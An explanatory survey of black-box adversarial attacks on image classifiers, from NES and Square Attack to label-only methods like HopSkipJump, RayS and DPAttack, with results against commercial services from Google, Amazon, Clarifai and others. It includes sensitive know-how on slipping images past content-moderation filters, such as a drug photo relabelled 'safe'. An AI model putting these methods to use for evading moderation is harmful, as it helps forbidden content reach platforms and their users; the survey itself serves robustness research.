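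Each pair repeats the hand calculation above. With one pair (n = 2), σ = 0.01 and scores of 0.812 and 0.808, the formula gives 0.2δ, which is the direction multiplied by its slope. With more pairs, the estimate is an average that gives the most weight to directions with steep slopes. The attacker then uses this estimate in place of the true gradient in PGD.

Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 queries per estimate for an image with 268,203 pixel values, so each estimate is rough. Twenty-five random directions typically give a cosine of about √(25/268,203), or 0.01, with the true gradient. This is still five times what a single random guess typically achieves, and a guess is as likely to point the wrong way as the right way. The small but consistent progress from these estimates adds up over a few hundred steps.

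Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested how accurate a gradient estimate has to be. They took the true gradient of a network on ImageNet photographs, kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the pixel values and chose the other signs at random. About half of the random signs were also correct, so about 60% were correct in total, which corresponds to p = 0.6 in the earlier example of a linear filter and a surrogate. A single FGSM step with ε = 0.05 using these signs still fooled the network on more than 60% of the photographs.

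Ilyas and colleagues used NES to make Inception-v3 output a randomly chosen wrong label for 99.2% of 1,000 images. The median attack took 11,550 queries, enough for 231 steps. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.05 (an L∞ limit), which is about 13 of the 256 grey levels.

*Prior Convictions* includes a proof that NES is close to the best possible method for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. In practice, the attacker knows that gradients at successive steps point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good first guess for the next one. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so the attacker can change whole square tiles instead of single pixels. With tiles of 10 by 10 pixels, there are a hundredth as many values to estimate.

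The resulting bandit attack keeps a running estimate of the gradient and corrects it with two queries at each step. It is named after bandit optimisation, in which a player learns only the result of the move it made. In untargeted L∞ attacks on Inception-v3 with at most 10,000 queries per image, the bandit attack failed on 4.6% of images, compared with 22.2% for NES. Its successful attacks took 1,117 queries on average, compared with 1,735 for NES.

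### Trying a change and keeping it if it helps

The attacker can also try random changes without estimating the gradient. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) describes one such method, SimBA. It picks a direction from a fixed set and adds a small step along it. If the correct label's score falls, SimBA keeps the change. If not, it tries subtracting the step, and if that fails too, it drops the direction and picks another.

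The directions are at right angles to one another, so they never cancel out, and the L2 size of the perturbation after T steps of size s is at most s√T. With s = 0.2, as in the experiments, 400 steps give a size of at most 4. The simplest directions each change a single pixel value, but smooth waves across the image work better. In a test on ResNet-50, either adding or subtracting the wave lowered the correct label's score for 98% of waves, compared with 73% for single-pixel changes.

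Guo and colleagues reported that untargeted attacks on ImageNet photographs took a median of 944 queries with single pixels and 582 with waves. Waves also took fewer queries in targeted attacks, with a median of 4,854 against 7,038. But they failed on about 2.5% of images even after 60,000 queries, while single pixels succeeded on every image. Attacking some images apparently requires fine detail that smooth waves cannot provide.

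SimBA makes many small changes, and it cannot undo a bad one. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use the full budget from the start. The L∞ version of their attack works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour, choose at random whether the whole square should be ε above or ε below the original image.
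3. Query the target and keep the new square only if the correct label's lead over its strongest rival has shrunk.
4. Repeat from step 2, using smaller squares as the attack goes on.

The first squares cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in an image of 224 by 224. Squares work well because the filters in a convolutional network process small square patches, and for a given number of changed pixels, a square contains more complete patches than any other shape. Experiments on ResNet-50 support this. Solid squares took 73 queries on average, while changing the same number of scattered pixels, each with its own random sign, took 401. On VGG-16, the median attack needed one query, so the stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images.

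Square Attack can even beat white-box attacks. Some networks have gradients that are close to zero or misleading around an image even though errors lie nearby. This problem, called gradient masking, can hinder attacks that follow the gradient but does little against those that don't use it, such as Square Attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ attacks, but gave the attacks an L2 budget of 2.5. The network kept 69.2% accuracy against PGD, a white-box attack, with one random start, 36.0% against PGD with a hundred, and 2.4% against Square Attack.

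The choice of what to minimise also affects how many queries an attack needs. An untargeted attack that only lowers the correct label's score can drift between several wrong labels without reaching any of them. *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) makes such attacks switch early on to targeting whichever wrong label then has the highest score. On ResNet-50, this raised success rates by up to 27 percentage points for attacks based on random search. It made no difference to the bandit attack or to attacks that already compare the correct label with the highest-scoring wrong label, as the standard Square Attack does.

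### When the target returns less

All these attacks assume that the target returns every score and answers unlimited queries. Ilyas and colleagues defined three more restricted settings. In the limited-query setting, the attacker still gets every score but can send only a fixed number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the target returns only the top few scores. In the label-only setting, it returns no scores, only the top label or several labels in order.

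An attacker with a limited number of queries doesn't need a new method. With a limit of 10,000 queries and 50 per gradient estimate, the attacker can take 200 steps. A targeted attack is harder when the model returns scores for only some labels, because the label the attacker wants is usually missing at first, leaving no score to measure.

Ilyas and colleagues solved this by starting with an image that already gets the label they want. To make the classifier label a picture of skiers "dog", they start with a picture of a dog and move it in steps toward the picture of the skiers, using NES between steps to keep the score for "dog" high. If a step makes "dog" drop off the list, they try a smaller one. The attack ends when "dog" is the top label and every pixel differs from the skiers picture by no more than the budget.

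In the label-only setting, the attacker replaces the missing score with a measure of stability. The attacker adds slight random noise to the image 50 times and records how high the target label ranks each time. The more often the image keeps that label under noise, the farther it probably is from the edge of the label's region. This measure changes gradually, so the attacker can use it with NES as if it were a score. But each measurement takes 50 queries, and a gradient estimate needs 50 measurements, for a total of 2,500 queries.

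The table shows results for targeted attacks on Inception-v3 with an L∞ budget of 0.05. In the last two rows, the model returned only its top label.

| Setting | Success rate | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| All scores | 99.2% | 11,550 |
| Top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million |

When the attacker could see only the top score, the attack needed about four times as many queries. Hiding that score too, leaving only the label, multiplied the number of queries by another 54. Other researchers soon found label-only attacks that needed far fewer queries, so withholding scores is a weaker defence than it first appeared.

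### Finding the boundary with yes-or-no answers

An attacker learns the most from labels near the decision boundary, where a small change to the image can flip the label. A point on the boundary is easy to find, because the label changes somewhere on the straight line between the original image and any image that the target model puts in a different category, such as random noise.

To find that place, the attacker queries the blend halfway along the line. If the target gives it the original label, the boundary lies between the halfway point and the noise image. Otherwise, it lies between the halfway point and the original. Each answer halves the stretch left to search, and the attacker continues with the midpoint of what remains. After ten answers, the stretch is 1/1,024 of the original line, and after twenty it is about one millionth.

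The blend at this point is usually full of visible noise. The boundary might be much closer to the original image in a different direction, and label-only attacks differ mainly in how they search for such a direction.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective label-only attack on deep networks for photographs. It takes a random walk along the boundary between images the target misclassifies and images it classifies correctly. At each step, it moves the image sideways at random, keeping the same distance from the original, and then slightly towards the original. The attack keeps the step if the target still misclassifies the result, and otherwise tries another. When the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the step, about half of the sideways moves should stay on the misclassified side. If far fewer do, the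 attack takes shorter steps.

The final perturbations were about as small as those from the best white-box attacks, but on ResNet-50 the walk took an average of 1.2 million queries to settle. Attackers who only want a change that people will not notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a picture of a Dalmatian and moved it towards a photograph of a cat. After about 10,000 queries, the picture clearly looked like the cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

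**HopSkipJump.** Boundary Attack learns almost nothing from a step that fails. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use every answer to work out which way the boundary faces. Starting from a point x on the boundary, the attacker queries B images around it and computes

(1 / B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b

where each u_b is a random direction of length 1, δ is a small distance, and φ is +1 if the target misclassifies the image and −1 if it does not. This is like the NES formula with a yes or no in place of each score. Directions that lead into the misclassified region add to the total, and directions that lead out of it subtract, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary. The attacker jumps that way, into the misclassified region, and then uses binary search to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original.

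Chen, Jordan and Wainwright used 100 ImageNet photographs to compare the two attacks on ResNet-50. The table gives the median L2 size of the perturbation in untargeted attacks.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 |

HopSkipJump achieved more with 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack did with 20,000. A perturbation of size 2.30 changes each pixel value by about 1.5 grey levels on average. Targeted attacks were much harder, with a median perturbation size of 10.95 even after 20,000 queries.

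**RayS.** Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, dropped gradient estimates altogether and designed an attack for L∞ budgets. They consider only directions d that change every pixel value by the same amount, up or down. For each direction, they define

g(d) = the smallest r for which the target misclassifies x + r · d/‖d‖₂

and look for the direction with the smallest g(d). The attack starts with every value going up. It then flips the whole image to going down, then tries flipping each half, each quarter and so on, keeping any flip that brings the boundary closer.

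Running a binary search to measure g(d) after every flip would waste queries, because most flips do not help. RayS therefore first sends one query in the new direction at the shortest distance found so far. It rejects the direction if the target classifies that image correctly, and otherwise runs a binary search to find the new, shorter distance.

On ResNet-50, with ε = 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, RayS fooled the network on 99.8% of 1,000 images, using 574 queries on average. HopSkipJump succeeded on 19.9% in the same test. This is hard to reconcile with the HopSkipJump paper, which reports a median L∞ perturbation of 0.017 on ResNet-50 after 5,000 queries. Since that median is well below 0.05, the attack should have fooled the network on more than half of the images. The two teams used different photographs, but that seems unlikely to explain the gap, which probably depends on how each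 team set up the attack. RayS is efficient, but its advantage over HopSkipJump may be smaller than Chen and Gu's comparison suggests.

Like Square Attack, RayS can expose networks that only appear robust. One network trained to resist attacks kept 75.3% accuracy on small photographs against PGD but only 46.9% against RayS. PGD was slightly stronger than RayS against a network trained by Mądry and colleagues' method, which does not rely on masking.

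### Using a surrogate to choose where to search

Hybrid attacks use a surrogate model to find promising directions, then query the target to check them. Suppose the surrogate's gradient matches the target's only weakly, with a cosine similarity of 0.05. The attacker can compute that gradient without querying the target. For an image with 150,528 pixel values, the attacker would otherwise have to measure about 0.05² × 150,528 ≈ 376 random directions, at two queries each, to get an equally good estimate.

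An early hybrid, the Biased Boundary Attack, follows the same walk as Boundary Attack but favours steps that agree with a surrogate's gradient. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright acknowledge that it needs far fewer queries than the original, but object that it depends on the surrogate resembling the target. Another approach searches for the target's gradient only among combinations of several surrogates' gradients, so it has far fewer directions to measure. If the true gradient lies mostly outside those combinations, extra queries will not find it.

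Newer hybrid attacks are designed to measure how reliable the surrogate is. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) describes Prior-OPT, a label-only attack that combines surrogate gradients with random directions and weights each surrogate by its measured usefulness. A bad surrogate then wastes a few queries but does not steer the search. According to the paper, earlier combinations of transfer and label-only attacks often perform poorly. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) describes PARS-OPT, which also adds surrogate gradients to a label-only search.

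The attacker can also first use a surrogate to learn what successful perturbations tend to look like. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) summarises several such methods. One, CGAttack, learns a probability distribution over perturbations from surrogates, then keeps part of it fixed and adjusts the rest by querying the target. Another, DifAttack, trains a network to separate an image's appearance from what makes it adversarial, then changes only the adversarial part.

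Query counts for hybrid attacks don't include the work of getting a surrogate model. Andriushchenko and colleagues raise this objection and note that training a surrogate is especially demanding for ImageNet. The objection is weaker when the attacker can download a suitable network or plans to use the same surrogate to attack many images.

### How far query counts have fallen

The table lists results for attacks on networks trained on ImageNet. The figures come from the papers that introduced each attack, except those for the bandit attack and the wave version of SimBA, which come from reruns by Andriushchenko and colleagues.

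| Attack | Target returns | Network and goal | Budget | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO (2017) | Scores | Inception-v3, untargeted | None set; average L2 of 1.2 | Up to about 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Label | ResNet-50, untargeted | None set; seeks smallest L2 | 1.2 million (average) | Not comparable |
| NES (2018) | Scores | Inception-v3, targeted | L∞ of 0.05 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
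| NES with noisy copies (2018) | Label | Inception-v3, targeted | L∞ of 0.05 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Bandit attack (2018, rerun) | Scores | Inception-v3, untargeted | L∞ of 0.05 | 957 (average) | 96.6% |
| SimBA (2019, rerun) | Scores | Inception-v3, untargeted | L2 of 5 | 651 (average) | 64.5% |
| HopSkipJump (2019) | Label | ResNet-50, untargeted | L2 of 2.3 | 5,000 (fixed) | About 50% |
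| Square Attack (2019) | Scores | Inception-v3, untargeted | L∞ of 0.05 | 197 (average) | 99.7% |
| RayS (2020) | Label | Inception-v3, untargeted | L∞ of 0.05 | 748 (average) | 98.9% |

The table exaggerates the real fall from hundreds of thousands of queries to hundreds. ZOO and Boundary Attack keep shrinking the perturbation after finding an error, while Square Attack stops at the first error within its perturbation budget. The NES rows are for targeted attacks, which are much harder on a network with 1,000 labels. The fairest comparison is between the bandit attack, Square Attack and RayS, which were tested on the same network with the same goal, perturbation budget and limit of 10,000 queries. Square Attack needed about a fifth as many queries as the bandit attack. RayS also needed fewer than the bandit attack, although it used only labels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks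 via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than label-only ones, but a good label-only attack can evidently need fewer queries than an older score-based one.

Average query counts can mislead even under identical conditions, because they usually cover only successful attacks. An attack that fails on every difficult image therefore appears to need few queries. With an L2 budget of 5 on Inception-v3, Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and SimBA 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on only 7.1%. On the images where both of these attacks and the bandit attack succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

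Using fewer queries saves an attacker money and time. In 2019 Google charged $1.50 per thousand image queries, according to Guo and colleagues, and accepted 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At those rates, 1.2 million queries would have cost $1,800 and taken about 11 hours. The 748 queries that RayS needed would have cost about a dollar and taken less than half a minute.

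Since 2020, researchers have worked mainly on smaller reductions in the number of queries and on attacks that work within tighter query limits. *ADBA* (2024), for instance, reduces the number of queries a label-only attack needs to compare two directions. The attacker tests both directions at one well-chosen distance instead of measuring the distance to the boundary in each. If the target misclassifies only one of the two images, the boundary must be closer in that image's direction. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) gives fewer than 100 queries as an example of a limited query budget and argues that earlier label-only attacks often start too far from the boundary to succeed within it.

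Perturbation budgets are also changing. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) covers parts of the image with small tilted rectangles and limits the attack to 1% or 2% of the image's area. This score-based attack needs few queries, but a visible patch differs so much from a faint change to every pixel that comparing query counts is little help in judging which attack is better.

All these counts weight every query equally. For someone attacking a content filter, a query that the filter flags as forbidden can be far worse than one it lets through, because it may get the attacker's account suspended.

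## How well have these attacks worked on commercial image services?

An attack's success is harder to measure on a commercial image service than on a public network, where the researcher knows every possible label and each test photograph has one correct answer. Commercial services return several labels per image, from a list that the provider may not publish. For example, when Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) sent a photograph of a baseball to Amazon's Rekognition for *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, it returned "Sports" (91.7%), "Sphere" (86.7%) and "Baseball" (78.9%). If an attack removes "Baseball" but leaves "Sports", it is unclear whether the service has made a mistake. Papernot and colleagues avoided this problem because they had trained their hosted models themselves, on ten digits. Anyone who attacks a finished product has to choose a rule for counting errors, and the choice has a large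 effect on the reported success rate.

### Early tests on Clarifai and Google

Clarifai sells image-recognition models, including some that screen uploads for nudity, drugs and other unwanted content. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks Using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018) attacked two of these models with finite differences, the technique behind ZOO. To save queries, they divided the pixels into random groups and measured one slope per group instead of one per pixel. The attack was easier because Clarifai returned a score for every category.

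Their attack on the nudity detector succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%), with about 200 queries and one minute per image. They picked the images themselves, and with a sample this small, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to almost 100%.

In one example, the attack on Clarifai's content-moderation model used a photograph of a white drug and a syringe. The model labelled the original "drug" with a confidence of 1.0. After 197 queries, and with each pixel value changed by at most 16 on a 256-level scale, it labelled the picture "safe" with a confidence of 0.67. The perturbation is fairly large, but a person can still easily see the drugs. Someone trying to get a picture past a filter may not mind visible noise as long as the content is recognisable.

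Bhagoji and colleagues also point out that many websites rent the same model. An attacker can open an account with the provider, find an altered image that fools the model, and then upload it to any site that uses that model. The image could still fail on a site with a stricter threshold.

Ilyas and colleagues' attack on Google Cloud Vision was harder because it was targeted and the service returned only some of its scores. They announced it in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), a post by their research group, labsix. They used the method described earlier, altering a picture of a dog to look more like one of skiers. The final image looked like the skiers, but Google's top labels were "Dog" (91%) and "Dog Like Mammal" (87%). The next labels, "Snow" (84%), "Arctic" (70%) and "Winter" (67%), still fitted the picture of skiers.

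This demonstration used a perturbation budget of 0.1, or about 26 grey levels, twice the budget in the paper's laboratory tests. The paper presents only this one image and doesn't give a success rate or the number of queries. It shows that a targeted attack on a large commercial service was possible, but not that such attacks were reliable or needed few queries.

Liu and colleagues had already sent Clarifai targeted adversarial examples built on several public networks, without using Clarifai's answers to improve them. Clarifai's labels differed from those of the public networks, so they counted an attack as successful if the returned labels were close in meaning to the target label. According to Ilyas and colleagues, 18% of the targeted examples transferred. Similar attacks on a public network had succeeded between 11% and 46% of the time, so Clarifai was about as vulnerable as expected.

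Brendel and colleagues used Boundary Attack on two specialised Clarifai models, one that recognises over 500 brands and one that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. They started with pictures that the model identified correctly and counted an attack as successful if the model then named a different brand or person, or none. Some of the perturbations were as small as those that fooled VGG-19, a public network, but the Clarifai models were generally harder to fool.

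### Noise, rotation and other crude changes

An attacker may not need an optimised perturbation. In *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (2019), Dou Goodman and Tao Wei of Baidu's X-Lab applied ordinary image edits to 100 photographs of cats and sent them to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They added random noise, rotated the pictures by 45 to 180 degrees, and removed all but one colour channel or turned them grey. One kind of noise turned 1% to 4% of the pixel values fully black or white.

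With suitable settings, these edits fooled Google, Microsoft and Clarifai close to 100% of the time and Amazon about half the time. Goodman and Wei suspect that Amazon cleans up images more before classifying them.

These rates are hard to take at face value because an attack counted as successful whenever the top label was anything other than "cat". Microsoft's service gave that label to only 58 of the 100 unaltered photographs, so by the same rule it was already wrong 42% of the time. The other three services labelled at least 97 of the original cats correctly, so the edits clearly affected their results. But the rule does not show whether a service stopped detecting the cat or still detected it and ranked another label first.

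Goodman and Wei also blended each cat picture with a second picture. When the cat made up 10% to 20% of the blend, the attack succeeded almost every time. They say people can still make out the cat at 20%. However, most of the image then comes from the second picture, so a label describing that picture is arguably correct.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, attacked services that detect forbidden images. They tested detectors of violence, politicians and pornography from Baidu, Google, Alibaba, Amazon and Microsoft, although not every company offered all three. Some attacks added noise, changed the brightness, or converted the image to greyscale or pure black and white. The other three searched for a perturbation, using a separate network to find the main subject, such as a person, and concentrating on its pixels. An attack succeeded if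 the detector's top label was no longer correct.

The table shows the success rates for pornography detectors. A dash means that the paper gives no result.

| Provider | Ordinary image processing | Single-pixel attack | Local search on the subject | Boundary attack on the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 100% | 13% | 34% | 46% |
| Google | 100% | 59% | – | 78% |
| Alibaba | 100% | 12% | 19% | 36% |
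| Amazon | 100% | 50% | – | – |
| Microsoft | 100% | 91% | 54% | 80% |

The search-based attacks did better on some of the other detectors, such as Baidu's violence detector, where they succeeded between 88% and 100% of the time. But the abstract overstates the success rate of attacks that locate the subject, giving it as over 90%. Across all the detectors, only four of the 27 results for the three search-based attacks are above 90%.

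Ordinary processing did best because it was allowed to change the picture much more. The noise, for example, could replace up to half of the pixels. Li and colleagues argue that a strict limit on the number of altered pixels makes little sense for this kind of attack, because people can recognise a politician even in a badly degraded photograph. That is reasonable if the attacker only wants to get a forbidden picture through, but without such a limit, these success rates are not comparable with those for perturbations meant to go unnoticed.

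The study used only the free allowance each provider gives its customers. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which responded positively.

### Transfer attacks on four platforms

Most tests on commercial services cover a few attacks and a few images. Mao and colleagues ran a much larger test on services from Google, Baidu, Amazon (AWS) and Alibaba (Aliyun). They compared 180 settings, each combining a surrogate model, a way of training it and one of nine attack algorithms. The surrogates were ResNet, VGG and Inception networks. Some were pretrained on all of ImageNet, while others were trained on only about 500 photographs in each of ten categories.

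In every setting, they altered the same 200 photographs, 20 from each category. This produced 36,000 adversarial examples, which they sent to all four services without using the services' answers to improve the examples. In a second experiment, the services had to tell men from women, a function Google did not offer.

To count errors, Mao and colleagues looked at how each service labelled the original photographs and wrote a list of acceptable labels for each category. For baseball, the list included "sports". They then ignored labels with low scores. The cut-off was 50% for Google and Amazon, and 10% for Baidu and Alibaba, which tend to give lower scores. They reported two rates:

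- The misclassification rate is the share of altered images for which the service returned no acceptable label above the cut-off.
- The matching rate is the share for which it returned the same wrong label as the surrogate.

The table gives the averages over the 162 settings with ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Misclassification rate | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
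| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

These rates are far lower than those for ordinary noise in the two 2019 studies, mainly because the rule for counting an image as misclassified is stricter. An image does not count if the service only describes it in more general terms. Any photographs that the service would have got wrong without an attack do count, so the attacks' true success rates may be slightly lower than those in the table.

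A high matching rate is easier to achieve than a high success rate for targeted attacks, because an image counts as a match even if the service returns the right label alongside the wrong one. On Alibaba, so many more images matched than were misclassified that at least a third of the matches must still have had an acceptable label.

In the experiment on telling men from women, average error rates ranged from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the service and on which sex it had to recognise. Amazon did best for both sexes. But Mao and colleagues warn against ranking the services by their results, since other images, categories or cut-offs could change the order.

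An attacker who chooses a method sensibly can expect a higher misclassification rate than the averages, which assume a method picked at random. Mao and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates how much each choice adds to the misclassification rate. For FGSM on a VGG-16 surrogate, their estimates add up to about 45% on Google, 42% on Baidu, 30% on Alibaba and 29% on Amazon. These totals are rough because they assume that the effects simply add together.

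Even these figures may be too low for a skilled attacker, because none of the nine algorithms used momentum, random resizing or several surrogates at once, all of which greatly improve transfer in the laboratory. A newer attack, described in *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), outperformed earlier transfer attacks on Baidu's service, one of the platforms tested. It searches for images around which both the surrogate's loss and its gradient stay steady.

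**Random noise fooled the services more often than the average attack did.** Mao and colleagues also tried noise that moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random. For each photograph, they drew up to 1,000 patterns, stopping if one fooled the surrogate, and sent the result to the services. The misclassification rate was 39.1% on Google, 36.7% on Baidu, 25.4% on Alibaba and 16.5% on Amazon. These rates are roughly double the average for the nine algorithms on Google, Baidu and Amazon, and four times the average on Alibaba.

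This seems to conflict with the earlier linear filter example, where random noise was a hundred times less effective than a designed perturbation. The size of the changes explains the difference. Several of the nine algorithms search for the smallest perturbation that fools the surrogate, while this noise changes every value by about 26 grey levels, which gives it an L2 size of about 89 on a 512 by 512 pixel image. Across the algorithms, the misclassification rate had a correlation above 0.8 with L2 size, but at most 0.41 with L∞ size.

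Some of what studies count as successful transfer may therefore be ordinary damage to the picture. The best check is to add random noise of the same L2 size to the original image and see how much better the designed perturbation does at fooling the service. Without that comparison, a success rate at a large budget is weak evidence that the attack has found a weakness shared by the surrogate and the target.

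**Which laboratory findings held.** Mao and colleagues compared their results with earlier conclusions from attacks on public networks.

| Earlier finding | Result on the commercial services |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | The surrogate's wrong label appeared for 3% to 10% of images on average |
| FGSM transfers better than attacks with many small steps | Confirmed |
| Simpler surrogates work better | Not in general; VGG-16 beat both shallower and deeper VGG networks |
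| VGG surrogates transfer much better than other designs | No design was consistently best |
| A larger L∞ budget greatly improves transfer | L2 size mattered much more |
| A wider gap between the surrogate's raw scores helps | Often not; the gap between its probabilities was a better guide |

Mao and colleagues explain FGSM's success much as Dong and colleagues did, arguing that many-step attacks tend to overfit the surrogate. But FGSM also moves every pixel value by the full budget, so its perturbations usually have a larger L2 size than PGD's within the same L∞ limit. This difference in size is a simpler explanation, and the experiment with random noise makes it quite plausible.

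Pretraining the surrogate on all of ImageNet made it about 5% more accurate and raised the matching rate by about two percentage points, but lowered the misclassification rate by about the same amount. Because the two rates moved in opposite directions, transfer seems to depend on more than how closely the surrogate resembles the target. Mao and colleagues conclude that "similarity" between models is hard to define in a way that predicts transfer. An attacker choosing a surrogate for an unknown service would therefore have to rely partly on trial and error.

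### What encoding and resizing do to an attack

*Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* (Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström, 2022, since updated) argues that laboratory studies of query-based attacks make the task too easy. Researchers usually add the perturbation to an image already shrunk to the model's input size, so the perturbation does not go through the encoding and resizing applied to an uploaded image. The criticism applies to several well-known attacks, including SimBA, Square Attack and the bandit attack.

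Saving an image as a JPEG may erase a faint perturbation made of fine detail. The encoder splits the picture into small blocks, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves, and rounds the fine waves most heavily. Another problem is that the bandit attack, according to Wu and colleagues, does not keep its pixel values within the valid range, so some of its reported successes may be images that nobody could upload.

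Resizing can cause greater difficulties. Suppose a service shrinks a photograph from 896 by 896 pixels to 224 by 224. Each new pixel replaces 16 old ones, but bilinear interpolation, a common method, may compute it from only the nearest four. The other 12 then have no effect on the score. An attacker who changes one of them to estimate the slope of the score will measure zero, and if an attack changes pixels at random, most of the changes will do nothing. The original photograph also has 16 times as many values to search as the resized one.

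Wu and colleagues tested three attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with an L∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. They attacked networks directly and through a service that encoded and resized the images. Square Attack and the bandit attack were much less successful against the service. SimBA succeeded only about 5% of the time in both cases.

The paper presents these as attacks on "cloud APIs", but the only service it describes testing is DeepAPI, which the researchers built themselves. DeepAPI runs the public networks VGG16, ResNet50 and Inception-v3. The researchers mention Google Cloud Vision and the tagging service Imagga as products that accept JPEG files, but give no results for either by name. Cost is one likely reason, since testing one attack on a commercial service could have cost up to $1,000 at around $1 per thousand queries.

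Using their own service let the researchers compare the same kinds of network with and without the extra processing. The experiment is good evidence that ignoring encoding and resizing inflates laboratory success rates, but it does not show how often the attacks would work on Google's or Imagga's own models.

The criticism also does not undermine the tests on live services. Bhagoji et al., Ilyas et al. and Mao et al. sent their images to the services themselves, so any perturbation that worked had survived the service's processing. Among laboratory results, the criticism most weakens the low query counts reported for attacks on public networks.

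An attacker can also adapt by guessing the model's input size. In the example above, someone who guesses 224 by 224 pixels can apply a single change to all the pixels in each 4 by 4 square. Shrinking the photograph then leaves the perturbation intact, and the attacker has to search only as many values as the small image contains. Wu and colleagues assume that a black-box attacker doesn't know the input size, but many public networks use one of a few standard sizes, so a guess has a fair chance of being right.

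Wu and colleagues also argue that attacks are slow, because a commercial service takes half a second to two seconds to answer each query. At that speed, 1,000 queries take 8 to 33 minutes. But they published a toolbox that sends many queries at once, which removes much of the delay unless the provider limits the query rate.

### Compression, detection and visible noise

Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, examined what happens after an attack has found an adversarial example. The attacker may want to post the image on a website that compresses it again, screens it for tampering or shows it to people. The researchers tested four attacks, each on 150 pictures of cats, which they altered within an L∞ budget of 0.1 to make a network label them "dog". The network was ResNet152V2, a public model running on their own computers, so the results do not measure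 any commercial service.

One of the attacks, ECLIPSE, was their own. It estimates the gradient from the target's scores, then blurs the estimate so that neighbouring pixels change together. It also uses a surrogate model to find the part of the image that matters most and concentrates there.

In the table, an adversarial example counts as having survived JPEG compression if its score for "dog" fell by less than 0.05. The last column shows how well a simple detector could tell altered images from originals. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

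| Attack | Median fall in score after JPEG | Survived JPEG | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 0.15 | 18.7% | 0.50 |
| SimBA, single pixels | 0.50 | 2.0% | 0.63 |
| SimBA, waves | 0.50 | 1.3% | 0.73 |
| Square Attack | 0.50 | 15.3% | 0.96 |

Panebianco and colleagues think ECLIPSE and Square Attack survived more often because their perturbations are coarser. The detector still caught 91% of Square Attack's adversarial examples, with almost no false alarms, because the attack's stripes and squares leave an obvious trace in the image's high frequencies.

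The researchers also asked 127 people to judge how altered the images looked. The wave version of SimBA did well here, while the single-pixel version and Square Attack did badly. None of the three older attacks did well on all three of compression, machine detection and human inspection.

The survival rates probably understate what a careful attacker could do. ECLIPSE stops as soon as the score for "dog" passes 0.5, which leaves almost no margin for compression. An attacker who expects compression could push the score higher, as Biggio and colleagues advise, or compress each candidate before querying the model. Either would probably take more queries or a larger perturbation, but the image would be more likely to work after uploading.

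### Success within about 20 queries

A label-only attack from January 2026 appears to contradict the sceptics. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* describes DPAttack, which spends its effort on finding a good starting direction. It works like this:

1. Divide the photograph into small blocks and describe each block as a sum of coarse and fine waves, as JPEG does.
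2. Measure how much the strength of each wave varies from block to block.
3. Generate random noise with the same mixture of waves.
4. Keep only the sign of the noise at each pixel value, so that every value goes up or down by the same amount.

None of these steps requires a query. They work because many networks are most sensitive to the same waves that vary most in ordinary photographs. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary was an average L∞ distance of 0.078 away in this direction, compared with 0.363 for random noise. Many images are therefore already misclassified, or close to it, before the search begins.

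Like RayS, the attack then improves the direction by flipping signs, but it flips whole runs of neighbouring values with the same sign instead of equal pieces of the image. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, an ImageNet photograph has about 11,000 such runs, compared with 150,528 separate values.

The researchers tested DPAttack and an earlier label-only attack, ADBA, on four commercial labelling services, using random ImageNet photographs. The table gives success rates for the version of DPAttack that chooses a block size for each image.

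| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Google | 53% | 100% | 100% |
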